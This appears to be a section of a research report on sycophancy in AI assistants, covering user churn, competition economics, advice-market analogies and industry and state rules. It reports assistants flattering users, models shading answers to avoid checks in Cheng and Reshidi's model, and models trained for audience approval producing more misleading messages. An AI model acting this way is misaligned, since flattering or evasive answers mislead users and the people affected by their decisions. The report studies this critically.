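That figure makes GPT-4o's following look smaller than it was. Only paying subscribers could select a model (Thurrott, *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February*, 2026), but OpenAI's percentage appears to cover all users. If one user in 20 paid (an invented share), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. If OpenAI calculated the percentage from roughly the 800 million weekly users it had in late 2025, 0.1% would be about 800,000 people.

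Everyone else may have used the newer models without preferring a less agreeable assistant. People seldom change a default, and those who were angry enough to cancel in August were no longer being counted. OpenAI also says that feedback from people who liked GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so users may have accepted the newer models because they had become more like GPT-4o.

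They did not necessarily become more sycophantic in the process. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 models and found no upward trend between 2024 and 2026, but their tests measured which arguments a model raised and would not have detected a warmer tone.

### People who left because ChatGPT agreed too much

Some users, by contrast, left ChatGPT because it flattered them. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written on r/ChatGPT between July and December 2025. They found people who had tried to stop the flattery, failed, and switched to a competitor with a more neutral or direct manner.

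The quoted switcher, User 6606, relied on ChatGPT for a start-up and tested it with weak business ideas, all of which it endorsed. At some point the user also instructed it to challenge faulty reasoning, and reported that it then pushed back gently. They also described moving to Grok, xAI's chatbot, which had surprised them by calling an offensive joke rude. The same person complained, found a remedy and switched, which suggests that the number of complaints would be a poor predictor of how many users leave.

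Others stayed but used ChatGPT for fewer things. One user stopped treating AI as a companion or asking it for recommendations, and advised others to do the same. A company would still count this person as an active user, but they had given up the kind of conversation in which sycophancy does the most harm.

The study classifies about 9.5% of the discussions as negative about sycophancy and 10.0% as positive, while about 8% concerned custom instructions to reduce it. It doesn't estimate how many people switched. The percentages are rough because they came from counting words, and some search terms, such as "letter" and "somewhat", have little to do with flattery. Reddit's users are also younger and more technical than most people. But the nearly even split is similar to Surge AI's, and it is striking on a forum that had been full of protests about GPT-5's coldness.

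Users also disagreed about which models were sycophantic. Some found GPT-5 too cold, while in the same months another complained that it "agrees with everything". Another recalled the April release of GPT-4o as objective and said the flattery began after May, nearly the reverse of OpenAI's account. User reports are therefore an unreliable guide to how sycophantic a model is.

Some users leave an assistant because it is too candid and others because it is too agreeable, so a company that wants to know how candour affects its user numbers has to subtract the users it keeps from those it loses. Suppose a candid version drives away six in every 100 users because they want agreement, but keeps two who would otherwise have left for Grok, for a net loss of four. Keeping those two benefits the public less than it appears to, since they would have found a more candid assistant anyway.

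### Where users went in 2026

The largest well-documented move away from ChatGPT had a political cause. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, which it said included safeguards. Built In's *Why Are Millions of Users Leaving ChatGPT for Claude?* (2026) reports that people who switched to Claude cited political and ethical concerns, and that Claude's paid subscribers more than doubled in 2026. The American Bazaar (2026), citing the analytics firm Sensor Tower, links a surge in ChatGPT uninstalls to OpenAI's $200 million defence contract.

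Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* distinguishes ethical and political reasons for leaving from frustration with the product, including its verbosity and sycophancy. Even 700,000 people would be less than 0.1% of the billion monthly users ChatGPT had reached by June.

Market data show a bigger shift. According to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a series of briefs from a firm that tracks app use, Claude's share of daily chatbot-app users in the United States rose from 1.5% in January to 13.1% in April, while ChatGPT's fell from 45.3% to 38.1%.

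The table keeps complaints, threats, cancellations and moves apart for the three episodes.

| | April 2025: too agreeable | August 2025: too cool | Early 2026: Pentagon agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complaints** | Many, no count | Many; one post had 10,000 upvotes | Many, no count |
| **Threats to leave** | No count | No count; the same post said "I'm done" | No count |
| **Cancellations or uninstalls** | No figure | Reported, no figure | 700,000 people reported leaving; uninstalls surged |
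| **Moves to a competitor** | No figure | No figure | Claude's US share rose from 1.5% to 13.1% |

ChatGPT was losing market share before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so GPT-5 can't explain the whole decline. Fortune (2026), using Apptopia's data, puts ChatGPT's share at 69.1% in January 2025. Apptopia's March brief shows its US share falling from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026, while the share of Google's Gemini rose from about 13% to 25%. Both sources give the same figure for January 2026, which suggests that the two series are comparable. If they are, ChatGPT lost about 12 points in the seven months to August 2025, when GPT-4o was mostly still the default, and another 12 in the next five months.

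The faster loss after August could mean that GPT-5's cooler style put people off. It could equally reflect Gemini's advantages, since Google builds it into Android phones and its search engine. Price may also have mattered. The Information reports that Google began including Gemini by default in its office software for companies, which gave them a reason to cancel paid subscriptions to ChatGPT or Claude.

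ChatGPT's share can fall without any users leaving. If it started with 57 of every 100 users and kept them all, its share would still drop to 42% once competitors had grown from 43 users to 79. University of Maryland's *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (2026) found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all growing. But Apptopia's March brief reports that the number of Americans who opened the ChatGPT app each day fell for four months in a row. Some users may have quit, and others may just have opened it less often.

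People can also use several assistants. In its July brief, Apptopia counted only people who opened an app at least five times in a month as its users. By that measure, 86% of American chatbot app users had one app in the second quarter of 2026, 11% had two and 3% had three or more. In a February brief, Apptopia counted anyone who had opened an app at least once, and about 20% had used at least two. The gap suggests that many people try a second assistant without adopting it.

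Users also divide their work among assistants. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users in June. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them and Gemini for 25%, yet Claude handled a third of coding tasks. A candid assistant might survive in the same way, if people kept using it for tasks on which they want correction and took their personal conflicts to a more agreeable one. Its company would lose some conversations but keep the customer. This would help the public less than the company, because agreeable assistants seem to mislead people most about personal conflicts.

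Stated preferences moved more slowly than app use. In YouGov surveys reported by eMarketer's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead* (2026), the share of generative AI users who preferred ChatGPT fell 5.9 points to 33.7% between February and July, while Gemini's rose 6.8 points to 18.2%. Neither the surveys nor the app data separate people who wanted more agreement from people who wanted less.

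### What a randomised rollout could show

OpenAI could measure the effect of candour separately from other differences, because it can randomly assign users to versions of ChatGPT. It would need two versions of the same model with the same speed, response length, memory, price and usage limits, differing only in whether they object when a user seems mistaken. To separate the effect of disagreement from that of bluntness, it could make a warm and a cool form of each, giving four versions.

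Existing users would complicate the result, as they did in August 2025, because any change takes away something they are used to. The company could avoid this by analyzing new users separately. If new users returned equally often to both versions while existing users left the candid one, the problem would be the transition, and advance notice might solve much of it.

Such a trial could also detect losses that academic experiments cannot. To have a good (80%) chance of detecting a difference d between two groups when a share p of users normally stays, each group needs roughly

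16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

people. If 80% of users normally stay for six months, detecting a difference of half a percentage point takes about 102,000 people per group. The three-week trial of agreeable, neutral and candid assistants had about 340 per group and could easily have missed a difference ten times as large. For ChatGPT, two groups of 102,000 would be about one in every 4,000 of its weekly users in late 2025.

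OpenAI could not tell from usage records alone whether candour reduced overreliance. It would need cases where it could establish who was right, such as code that either runs or fails. It could then count how often people accepted ChatGPT's correct objections and how often they accepted its wrong ones.

A trial inside one company would still miss the effect of publicity, which seems to have turned opinion against HH after a favourable test. It also would not show which assistant people used after they left, or how many wrong answers they accepted from it. Without that count of wrong answers, OpenAI could work out how much business it lost by being candid, but not whether the public was better off. It could get a rough answer by asking people who cancelled what they had switched to, then testing those products on the same questions.

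## When competition rewards agreement: other advice markets and economic models

OpenAI has never said how many people left when ChatGPT became less agreeable. Garages, doctors and credit-rating agencies have been giving unwelcome verdicts for much longer, and researchers have records of how their customers reacted. Economists have also modeled competition between advisers. In some models it makes advice more accurate, and in others it leads advisers to tell people what they already believe.

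### Garages that pass dirty cars

New York State requires cars to pass an emissions test, which private garages carry out. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests from 2007 to 2010. The state fixes the price, so garages cannot offer discounts, but they can attract drivers by making the test easier to pass. A mechanic can, for example, clear a car's stored fault codes just before the test.

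Owners whose car failed its test were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year, a direct measure of churn. A failed test can bring a garage immediate repair work, but the owner may take the car elsewhere, and years of servicing are worth more than one repair.

Garages with more rivals nearby passed a larger share of cars. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles was associated with a pass rate 0.09 percentage points higher, after adjustment for the car's model, age and mileage. The average pass rate was 93%, so this amounts to about one extra pass for every 80 failures. Bennett and colleagues do not call the result definitively causal, because garages choose where to open. But the details suggest cheating. The effect was close to zero for cars built from 2001 onwards, whose tests are harder to manipulate, and for luxury cars, whose owners switch garages less. Sites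 that test only their own organisation's vehicles, and so have no customers to lose, showed no increase. The increase was largest at new garages, which had few regular customers.

The effect in New York may be small because drivers there already had plenty of garages to choose from. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studies Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each area and about half the areas have only one. The data cover more than 15 million inspections of older cars. When a competitor arrived, the existing firms' overall pass rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Their pass rate on the emissions test alone rose from 90% to about 95%, roughly halving the share of cars that failed it.

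The rise was largest where a first rival ended a monopoly, and further competitors added little. Firms also began passing more cars at least six months before the rival opened, presumably to build a reputation for leniency. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many stations, they also found almost no effect.

If assistants resemble garages, one more competitor would change little, because users can already choose among several. Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that sycophancy has not risen since 2024 would then not be reassuring, because competition might have increased it before their measurements began. But the trend would also be flat if competition had no effect, so the finding can't show whether assistants do resemble garages.

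### Doctors who refuse and agencies that rate

Jerant and colleagues (2018) surveyed patients after 1,319 visits to primary-care doctors. Patients made at least one request in 68% of visits, and doctors granted 1,441 of 1,691 requests (85%), according to I.M. Matters (2017), a publication of the American College of Physicians. Patients who did not get a referral or new medicine they had asked for rated the visit about 20 percentile points lower than patients who did. The gap was about 10 points for pain medication and laboratory tests. Refusing an antibiotic or a scan made no clear difference to ratings.

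This evidence is weaker than the garage data. *When Physicians Say No*, by Magnan, Franks and colleagues, describes an observational study of the same visits, to 56 doctors, in which the patients themselves reported whether they got what they asked for. Unhappy patients may have been more likely to remember a refusal. The survey also measured satisfaction, not whether anyone changed doctors. A doctor who grants 85% of requests is not necessarily sycophantic, because many of the requests may have been sensible.

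Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its debts. The company pays for the rating and wants a high one, while the investors who rely on it want an accurate one. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated this business until a smaller agency, Fitch, increased its share of ratings in a typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) compared industries where Fitch grew faster with those where it grew more slowly.

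The two older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger market share, and those ratings were worse at predicting default. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies rated as safe, compared with only 2.2 times when its share was high. Financial ratios from companies' accounts predicted default equally well in both cases, which counts against the alternative explanation that Fitch grew where default was hard to predict.

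Becker and Milbourn think the most likely cause is that competition made a good reputation less valuable. Suppose, using invented figures, that a generous rating earns an agency $50,000 now but costs it $80,000 in future business because investors stop trusting its judgement. An honest rating is then more profitable. If a rival has already taken half of that future business, the agency loses only $40,000, and the generous rating becomes more profitable. An AI company that expects large profits for years has a similar reason to protect its reputation, and a price war would weaken that reason.

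Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute the result in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* They re-examined Fitch's growth, allowing for unobserved differences between industries, and found no sign that it had inflated ratings. Competition has improved some financial advice. Becker and Milbourn cite research showing that share analysts' forecasts became less biased when more analysts followed a company. Investors pay for those forecasts indirectly and soon find out whether they were right. Errors in a bond's rating can take much longer to show, because the bond may take ten or twenty years to mature.

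### Who pays for a false verdict

As with all these advisers, an assistant's frank answers can displease the customers it depends on. The similarity is much weaker in other respects.

| | Emissions test | Medical request | Credit rating | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the adviser** | The driver | The patient, within limits | The company being rated | The user or an employer |
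| **Who bears most of the cost of a false "yes"** | People who breathe the air | The patient | Investors | Usually the user, sometimes people around them |
| **Does the person choosing want the truth?** | Seldom | About their health, yes | Seldom | Often for work, less often about a quarrel |
| **When do mistakes show?** | Almost never | After days or years | After years | After minutes for code, perhaps never for a quarrel |

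A driver with a dirty car gains from a false pass, but the meal-kit user gains nothing from a false endorsement and will lose $36 on every customer. The evidence from garages is therefore too pessimistic for business plans, code and tax returns, where the person who chooses the assistant also suffers from its mistakes. It applies better to personal conflicts. If an assistant wrongly tells someone that they owe their sister no apology, part of the harm falls on the sister, who did not choose the assistant.

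However, competition may encourage leniency even when customers bear the harm themselves. Chilean inspections also cover safety, and faulty brakes endanger the driver, yet competition raised the pass rate for safety checks by about as much as for emissions. Air pollution rose by about 20% at monitoring stations in areas where a competitor had arrived, but accidents did not detectably increase. Barahona and colleagues suggest that drivers learned about mechanical problems even when their cars passed, and repaired them later or drove more carefully. A mechanic can pass a faulty car and still warn the driver. An AI assistant's user usually doesn't need a certificate, and if the assistant replies with a cheerful launch announcement, the user gets no warning.

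The medical study is closest to an assistant's situation, because patients want to get well and also want the treatment they came for. But doctors can lose their licences, have a professional duty to refuse harmful treatment and, in many places, have more patients than they can see. A chatbot company has weaker obligations and can always take on another customer.

### Why a contradiction looks like a mistake

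The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro showed in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006) that people can have good reason to distrust a source that contradicts them. They wrote about newspapers, but the reasoning applies to any source whose quality is uncertain.

Suppose a user is 70% sure that the answer to a question is yes. The assistant is equally likely to be excellent (always right) or ordinary (right 80% of the time). An excellent assistant would say no 30% of the time, whenever the answer is no. An ordinary one would say no 38% of the time, because it sometimes says no when the answer is yes. Hearing no therefore lowers the chance that the assistant is excellent from 50% to 44%, while hearing yes raises it to 53%.

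An ordinary assistant whose evidence favors no therefore looks better if it says yes, even though no is right 63% of the time in that situation. The user has reasoned correctly, given their belief that the assistant reports its evidence honestly. Lu and Yin's participants, who thought more highly of a model that agreed with them, may have reasoned this way.

The incentive reverses if the user later learns the truth. A right answer then raises the user's estimate of the chance that the assistant is excellent to 56%, whether or not the user expected that answer, and a wrong answer lowers it to zero. An ordinary assistant ends up with an average reputation of 35% if it says no and 20% if it says yes, so it does better by being honest. Feedback similarly outweighed earlier agreement in Lu and Yin's second experiment.

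Competition can partly substitute for feedback. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's account, a newspaper that slants a story takes a greater risk when independent rivals cover it, because their reports may expose the mistake. This works only if the rivals do not share the slant and readers see their reports. A second chatbot therefore cannot expose the first one's mistakes to a user who never sees its answers.

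### Shading an answer to avoid a check

People can also check answers themselves, but whether this makes assistants more honest depends on which answers they check, as Cheng and Reshidi (2026) show in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*. (This is a different Cheng from the one who led the experiments on personal conflicts.) They imagine a company that advertises high accuracy on, say, graduate mathematics. A user then asks about tax, where the assistant is less reliable. The company gains nothing from agreement itself, but it wants the assistant to look as good at tax as it is at mathematics, and it decides in training how the assistant turns its estimates into answers.

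Suppose the user expects the answer to be 50 and the assistant's best estimate is 70. That estimate is uncertain, and the average squared distance between it and the truth is 700. Suppose also that the user checks 30% of answers that match expectations, 40% of those that are 10 away and 50% of those that are 20 away. When the company advertises almost perfect accuracy, its best policy is to minimise the chance of a check multiplied by the average squared error that a check would reveal. (The numbers are invented, but the rule is Cheng and Reshidi's.)

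| Answer given | Chance of a check | Average squared error | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| **70 (honest)** | 50% | 700 | 350 |
| **60** | 40% | 800 | 320 |
| **50 (what the user expects)** | 30% | 1,100 | 330 |

The company does best if the assistant says 60. That answer is less accurate than 70, but it attracts less scrutiny. Full agreement is too risky, because a check would reveal a larger error.

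If the user checked every answer equally often, the assistant would have no reason to flatter, but it would still not be quite honest. A highly accurate adviser relies on its evidence more than on what people already think, so its answers tend to be bolder. A less accurate one has to exaggerate to look equally accurate. In Cheng and Reshidi's illustration, an assistant that estimates 70 would say 86 if users never checked, and 74 if they checked a quarter of all answers.

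This conclusion differs from Gentzkow and Shapiro's because the two theories concern different kinds of question. When the answer is yes or no, a poor source contradicts well-founded expectations too often, so people take agreement as a sign of quality. When the answer is a number, they take boldness as a sign of quality instead, because a poor source that reports honestly stays too close to what they expect. In that case, flattery arises only because surprising answers are checked more often.

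It is unknown whether users of assistants check in this way. Yazan and colleagues found that checking was mostly a fixed personal habit, which would favour exaggeration, but their participants had not given the chatbot an opinion it could contradict. No one has shown that companies slant answers to avoid scrutiny, either. If they do, removing users' ratings from training would not remove the motive. Making the assistant nearly as good at tax as its advertising implies would remove it, because checking would then expose little.

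### Rivals with different faults

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) offer a more hopeful theory in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. They assume that no company's assistant is aligned with the user. They find that users can still get good advice from several such assistants if their interests are close to some weighted average of the companies' interests, so that the companies' biases cancel out.

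In the paper's example, a doctor consults assistants made by two drug companies. Suppose drug A would do a patient 6 units of good and drug B would do 4. Each company adds 3 units to the value of its own drug, so A's assistant scores the drugs 9 and 4, while B's scores them 6 and 7. The average scores are 7.5 for A and 5.5 for B, a gap of 2, which is the same as the difference in benefit to the patient. The paper shows mathematically that when the average preserves this difference, competition can give the doctor results close to those from a perfectly loyal assistant.

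Flattery is different because the companies' biases point in the same direction. Suppose an honest reply is worth 6 to the user and an agreeable one 4, but one company gains an extra 3 from agreement and another an extra 5. The first company then values the honest reply at 6 and the agreeable one at 7, while the second values them at 6 and 9. Every weighted average of the two companies' values favours agreement, so adding a third company with the same bias would not help. Adding a company that gained from disagreeing would help, but few companies have an obvious reason to favour disagreement.

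Collina and colleagues prove one version of their result for a user who consults every assistant and another for a user who tries them all and picks the one that leads to the best decisions. Real users may instead pick the one that makes them feel understood, as most people did when they tried an agreeable, a neutral and a candid assistant side by side. The theory also assumes that companies care what users do, such as which drug they prescribe, and gain nothing merely from being chosen, so it fits hidden advertising better than sycophancy.

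The researchers tested whether suitable averages exist. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, then created up to 100 imperfect copies of it by rewording its instructions. The best weighted mixture of the copies matched the original much better than any single copy did. Mixtures of language models' answers to opinion polls also came closer to people's answers than any single model's answers did. These results show that a good mixture can exist, but someone who uses only one app does not get the mixture's answers.

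A follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), studies markets with many different users. It finds that competition can serve all of them well if companies tailor their assistants to each person. If each company must offer everyone the same assistant, it may withhold useful information from everybody because it dislikes what some users would do with it. Good results are then assured only if the companies compete for each user separately. This supports personalisation, which people who worry about flattery usually regard as a danger. But because companies can also tailor flattery, the argument holds only where users reward a tailored assistant for helping them.

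### Training for sales, votes and clicks

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over an audience and measured what else changed. They used two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Another model simulated an audience of 20 different people, who compared two messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained Qwen and Llama on the winning messages and, in the version shown here, also on the audience's comments.

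| | Gain in win rate over the untrained model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales, Qwen** | +0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| **Sales, Llama** | +5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| **Elections, Qwen** | +3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| **Elections, Llama** | +4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| **Social media, Qwen** | +7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| **Social media, Llama** | +2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

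Deception increased in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The abstract reports "188.6% more disinformation" on social media, which sounds more dramatic than the actual rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. It also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but those figures come from different models. Llama made the 4.9-point gain and produced 26% more disinformation.

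The figures mostly do not support the implication, in the word "bargain", that deception produced the success. The share of Llama's sales pitches that were misleading rose by only 0.3 percentage points. Even if every additional misleading pitch turned a certain loss into a win, that would explain only 0.3 points of a 5.9-point gain. Qwen's extra disinformation on social media could explain at most 3.1 of 7.5 points. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps livelier writing, so a company that filtered out the false claims might keep most of its sales.

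The audience in these simulations never used the product or found out whether a story was true. This resembles asking users to rate advice before it has had any consequences, which led to bad purchases in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop. El and Zou also tested one group of sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 56% of 925 comparisons. These people could not try the products either.

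### When competition favours accuracy

Much of the disagreement between these theories depends on whether users discover mistakes. A programmer finds out within minutes that code does not run, so a company that sells a flattering coding assistant risks its reputation. Users may never discover that advice about a friendship was bad, so the same company could face pressure to be accurate about code but agreeable about friendships.

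Even when users get good feedback, they give candid advice too little credit. If the meal-kit user follows an agreeable assistant and launches, the losses will show that the assistant was wrong. If the user follows a candid one and drops the plan, there are no losses to show that the objection was right. A wrong objection is equally hard to detect, because nobody sees the profits the business would have made. Users can therefore learn from experience to distrust flattery without learning which objections to trust.

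An outside tester could ask many assistants about plans whose outcomes are already known, then publish how often each one objected rightly and wrongly. Users cannot learn this from their own chats. But these results would promote accuracy only if users were looking for it. Some drivers compare garages to find the most lenient one, and people who want to avoid criticism could use the published results in the same way.

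Using several assistants can also expose mistakes, if the assistants don't all make the same ones. Suppose two assistants each endorse a user's mistaken claim 40% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will endorse it only 16% of the time, and the user will hear at least one objection the other 84% of the time. If both are responding to the same hint in the user's question, they may endorse it together 40% of the time, and the second endorsement will look like confirmation. All 102 models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested leaned towards the user, so shared errors are a real danger.

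Hearing an objection may not be enough, either. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams usually rejected a correct answer from one AI system when another backed their own wrong answer. Most regular users of chatbot apps stick to one, so they do not hear a second opinion.

An employer that buys an assistant for its staff can avoid several of these problems. It pays for their mistakes, it can compare results across hundreds of people, and an employee who dislikes being corrected cannot cancel the contract. Barahona and colleagues suggest a similar restriction for car inspections in Chile. If the country will not give each area a single firm, it could assign each driver to a station and tax switching. An employer has less control, because staff can use a more agreeable chatbot on their own phones. The employer would also lose its advantage if it chose products by staff ratings, since ratings favoured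 the less effective exercise in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment.

Employers do not always want accuracy, though. A firm that buys an assistant to check its engineers' calculations will suffer if the assistant is wrong. A shop that buys one to answer customers' questions is closer to a company paying for its own credit rating, because someone else relies on the answer. If the assistant tells a hesitant customer that an unsuitable television is a great choice, the shop makes a sale and loses only if the customer finds out and returns the television or stops shopping there.

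## Honesty rules for the whole industry: what exists and the case for and against

A company that sells to careful employers may do well with a candid assistant, but one that sells to individuals may fear losing them to a rival whose assistant flatters them. The rival may have the same fear. If so, neither will make its assistant more candid unless a rule binds both. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does what is best for itself whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

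### Two companies and one temptation

Suppose, with invented figures, that companies A and B share a market and each earns $50 million a month when both of their assistants are candid. If only one company makes its assistant agreeable, it takes $15 million a month of business from the other. An agreeable assistant also costs its company $8 million a month in lawsuits, bad publicity and withdrawn releases. The table gives monthly profits in millions of dollars.

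| | B is candid | B is agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| **A is candid** | A 50, B 50 | A 35, B 57 |
| **A is agreeable** | A 57, B 35 | A 42, B 42 |

If B is candid, A earns $57 million by being agreeable and $50 million by being candid. If B is agreeable, A earns $42 million by being agreeable and $35 million by being candid. A therefore earns $7 million more by being agreeable whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both choose to be agreeable and earn $42 million each, although each would earn $50 million if both were candid.

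The $7 million is the $15 million of business that moves minus the $8 million cost of flattery. Flattery is profitable only while the business that moves is worth more than flattery costs, so the argument for an industry-wide rule depends heavily on two amounts that nobody outside the companies has measured.

### Facts that would make this the wrong table

If only $5 million of business moved, a lone flatterer would earn $47 million (50 + 5 − 8), less than the $50 million it would earn by staying candid. A candid company facing a flatterer would earn $45 million, more than the $42 million it would earn by flattering too. Both companies would then choose candour without any rule.

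The trap also disappears for the companies if flattery costs them nothing. Each would earn 50 whether both were agreeable or both were candid, so neither would have a reason to want a rule. The only case for one would then be the harm to users and the people around them. If two candid assistants made many people give up on assistants altogether, costing each company more than $8 million, the companies would earn more in the agreeable market and would lobby to keep it.

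How much business would move seems to depend on where a company starts and whether it makes its assistant more or less agreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people did not want more flattery than a default-style chatbot gave them, so a company that made its default assistant more agreeable would probably attract few customers. But most companies considering candour would be making their assistants less agreeable, and the experiments on personal conflicts suggest that this would lead to a real loss of business. The table may therefore explain why companies stay at today's level of flattery, but it does not imply that they are racing to increase it. It may also apply to personal conflicts but not to tasks such as working on spreadsheets.

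Companies make this choice repeatedly, which gives them another way to stay candid. If B matched A's flattery after a month, A would gain $7 million in the first month and then earn $8 million a month less than if both had stayed candid. A company that cared about next year's profits would not start flattering users. But this restraint works only if each company can quickly see that the other has started, and it is harder to sustain as the number of companies grows.

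### What companies have promised

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, had a passage against sycophancy by early 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*, OpenAI wanted ChatGPT at that time to be a firm sounding board, not a sponge that hands out praise. That April, OpenAI released an update that it had to withdraw for flattery. Its launch process had no test for sycophancy, despite the rule in the Model Spec.

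OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the guidance is now organised around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An assistant could satisfy a narrow reading of this value and still flatter the meal-kit user by praising the recipes and never mentioning the margins.

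*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another passage that bears more directly on flattery, in which OpenAI warns about both paternalism and a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". OpenAI wants the model to point out information and consequences the user may have overlooked, such as the possibility of regretting an angry email, and then leave the decision to the user. This is close to candid disagreement. In the meal kit case, the model would show the user the subtraction and then help write the launch announcement if they still wanted it.

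How strictly the model must follow such a passage depends on its rank, because OpenAI distinguishes hard rules from defaults that users can change. As Mowshowitz explains, a user can explicitly override a "user-level" principle, while even hints about what the user wants are enough to override a "guideline". The October 2025 edition did not let customisation override anything above the guideline level (OpenAI, 2025). A user-level rule against flattery would therefore protect people who never asked for flattery, but not those who explicitly did.

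OpenAI also concedes that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). The article also reports that OpenAI has deleted most of its detailed style rules, and that the models' style is now supposed to follow users' preferences more closely. Whether this encourages flattery depends on whether the models treat agreement as a matter of style.

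The constitution that describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have goes further on honesty. The company wants Claude to avoid sycophancy and even the white lies that many people consider polite. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026.

The companies do most of the checking themselves. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), OpenAI published tests of how well its models follow the Spec, and Anthropic used its own model to grade Claude's advice on relationships. Outside researchers have tested many models for sycophancy, including the 11 in Cheng and colleagues' study and the 102 in Conlon and Schwardmann's. But they used their own definitions, so a bad result does not show that a company broke its code. A company that did break its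 code would face embarrassment rather than a fine, and it could rewrite the code. In the payoff table, a voluntary code matters only if breaking it lowers the company's payoff from flattery.

### The attorneys general and their sixteen requests

On 9 December 2025, the attorneys general of 42 US states and territories wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They define sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. They take several examples, such as fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, from OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update. They define a delusional output as one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user", which is broad enough to include an ordinary arithmetic mistake.

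The attorneys general argue that existing state laws may already apply. Those laws require companies to warn users of risks, and forbid them to market defective products or treat customers unfairly or deceptively. The letter contains 16 requests, and the companies had until 16 January 2026 to commit to them. Two requests concern only children, and another covers when to report conversations about self-harm, violence or drugs. Most of the rest also apply to flattery of adults. They include safety tests before release, published results, independent audits, recalls of models whose flattery a company cannot control, and training on sycophancy for the people who rate replies.

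The attorneys general also want companies to separate decisions about safety from decisions about revenue, and to tie managers' performance reviews to safety as well as growth. Those two requests address the incentive shown in the payoff table. Their request for a permanent warning on the chat screen looks less promising. In the experiment described earlier, warning banners made people less willing to return but no less swayed by the flattery.

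Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* says that letters like this have no legal force, though they can prepare the ground for later action. Inside Investigator describes this one as a threat of civil and criminal prosecution. California is not among the signatories listed in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), although the letter gives California addresses for 11 of the 13 companies. An earlier letter from 44 attorneys general, announced in the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025), dealt only with chatbots' conversations with children.

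### China's ban on "excessively catering to users"

In March 2026, Cheng and colleagues called sycophancy a "currently unregulated category of harm". Two weeks later, China published rules that forbid one form of it. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), Article 8 bans "excessively catering to users", making them emotionally dependent or addicted, and harming their relationships with other people. These appear together as one item, so it is unclear whether flattery alone breaks the rule or must also make the user dependent or damage a relationship. A separate item forbids emotional manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions against their own interests.

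The rules took effect on 15 July (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*), but they cover much less than chatbots in general. When China released a draft in December 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) was unsure whether it would cover only AI companions or virtually all chatbots. The final version applies to services that imitate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction. It excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants and education unless they involve such interaction. It would almost certainly not cover the meal-kit exchange. It is less clear whether it would cover a general assistant that someone used every evening to discuss a quarrel.

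Providers must submit a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. It must cover how the provider handles training data, emergencies, complaints, minors and elderly people. Latham & Watkins' list of the required contents does not include measuring how often the service flatters users, so a provider could complete the assessment without knowing how often that happens.

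The fines are small. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined up to RMB 100,000, or about $15,000. That is one month's revenue from 750 subscribers paying $20 each. The maximum doubles when the violation endangers someone's life or health. The authorities can also suspend new registrations or order the provider to stop the service, which would be far more costly than the fine.

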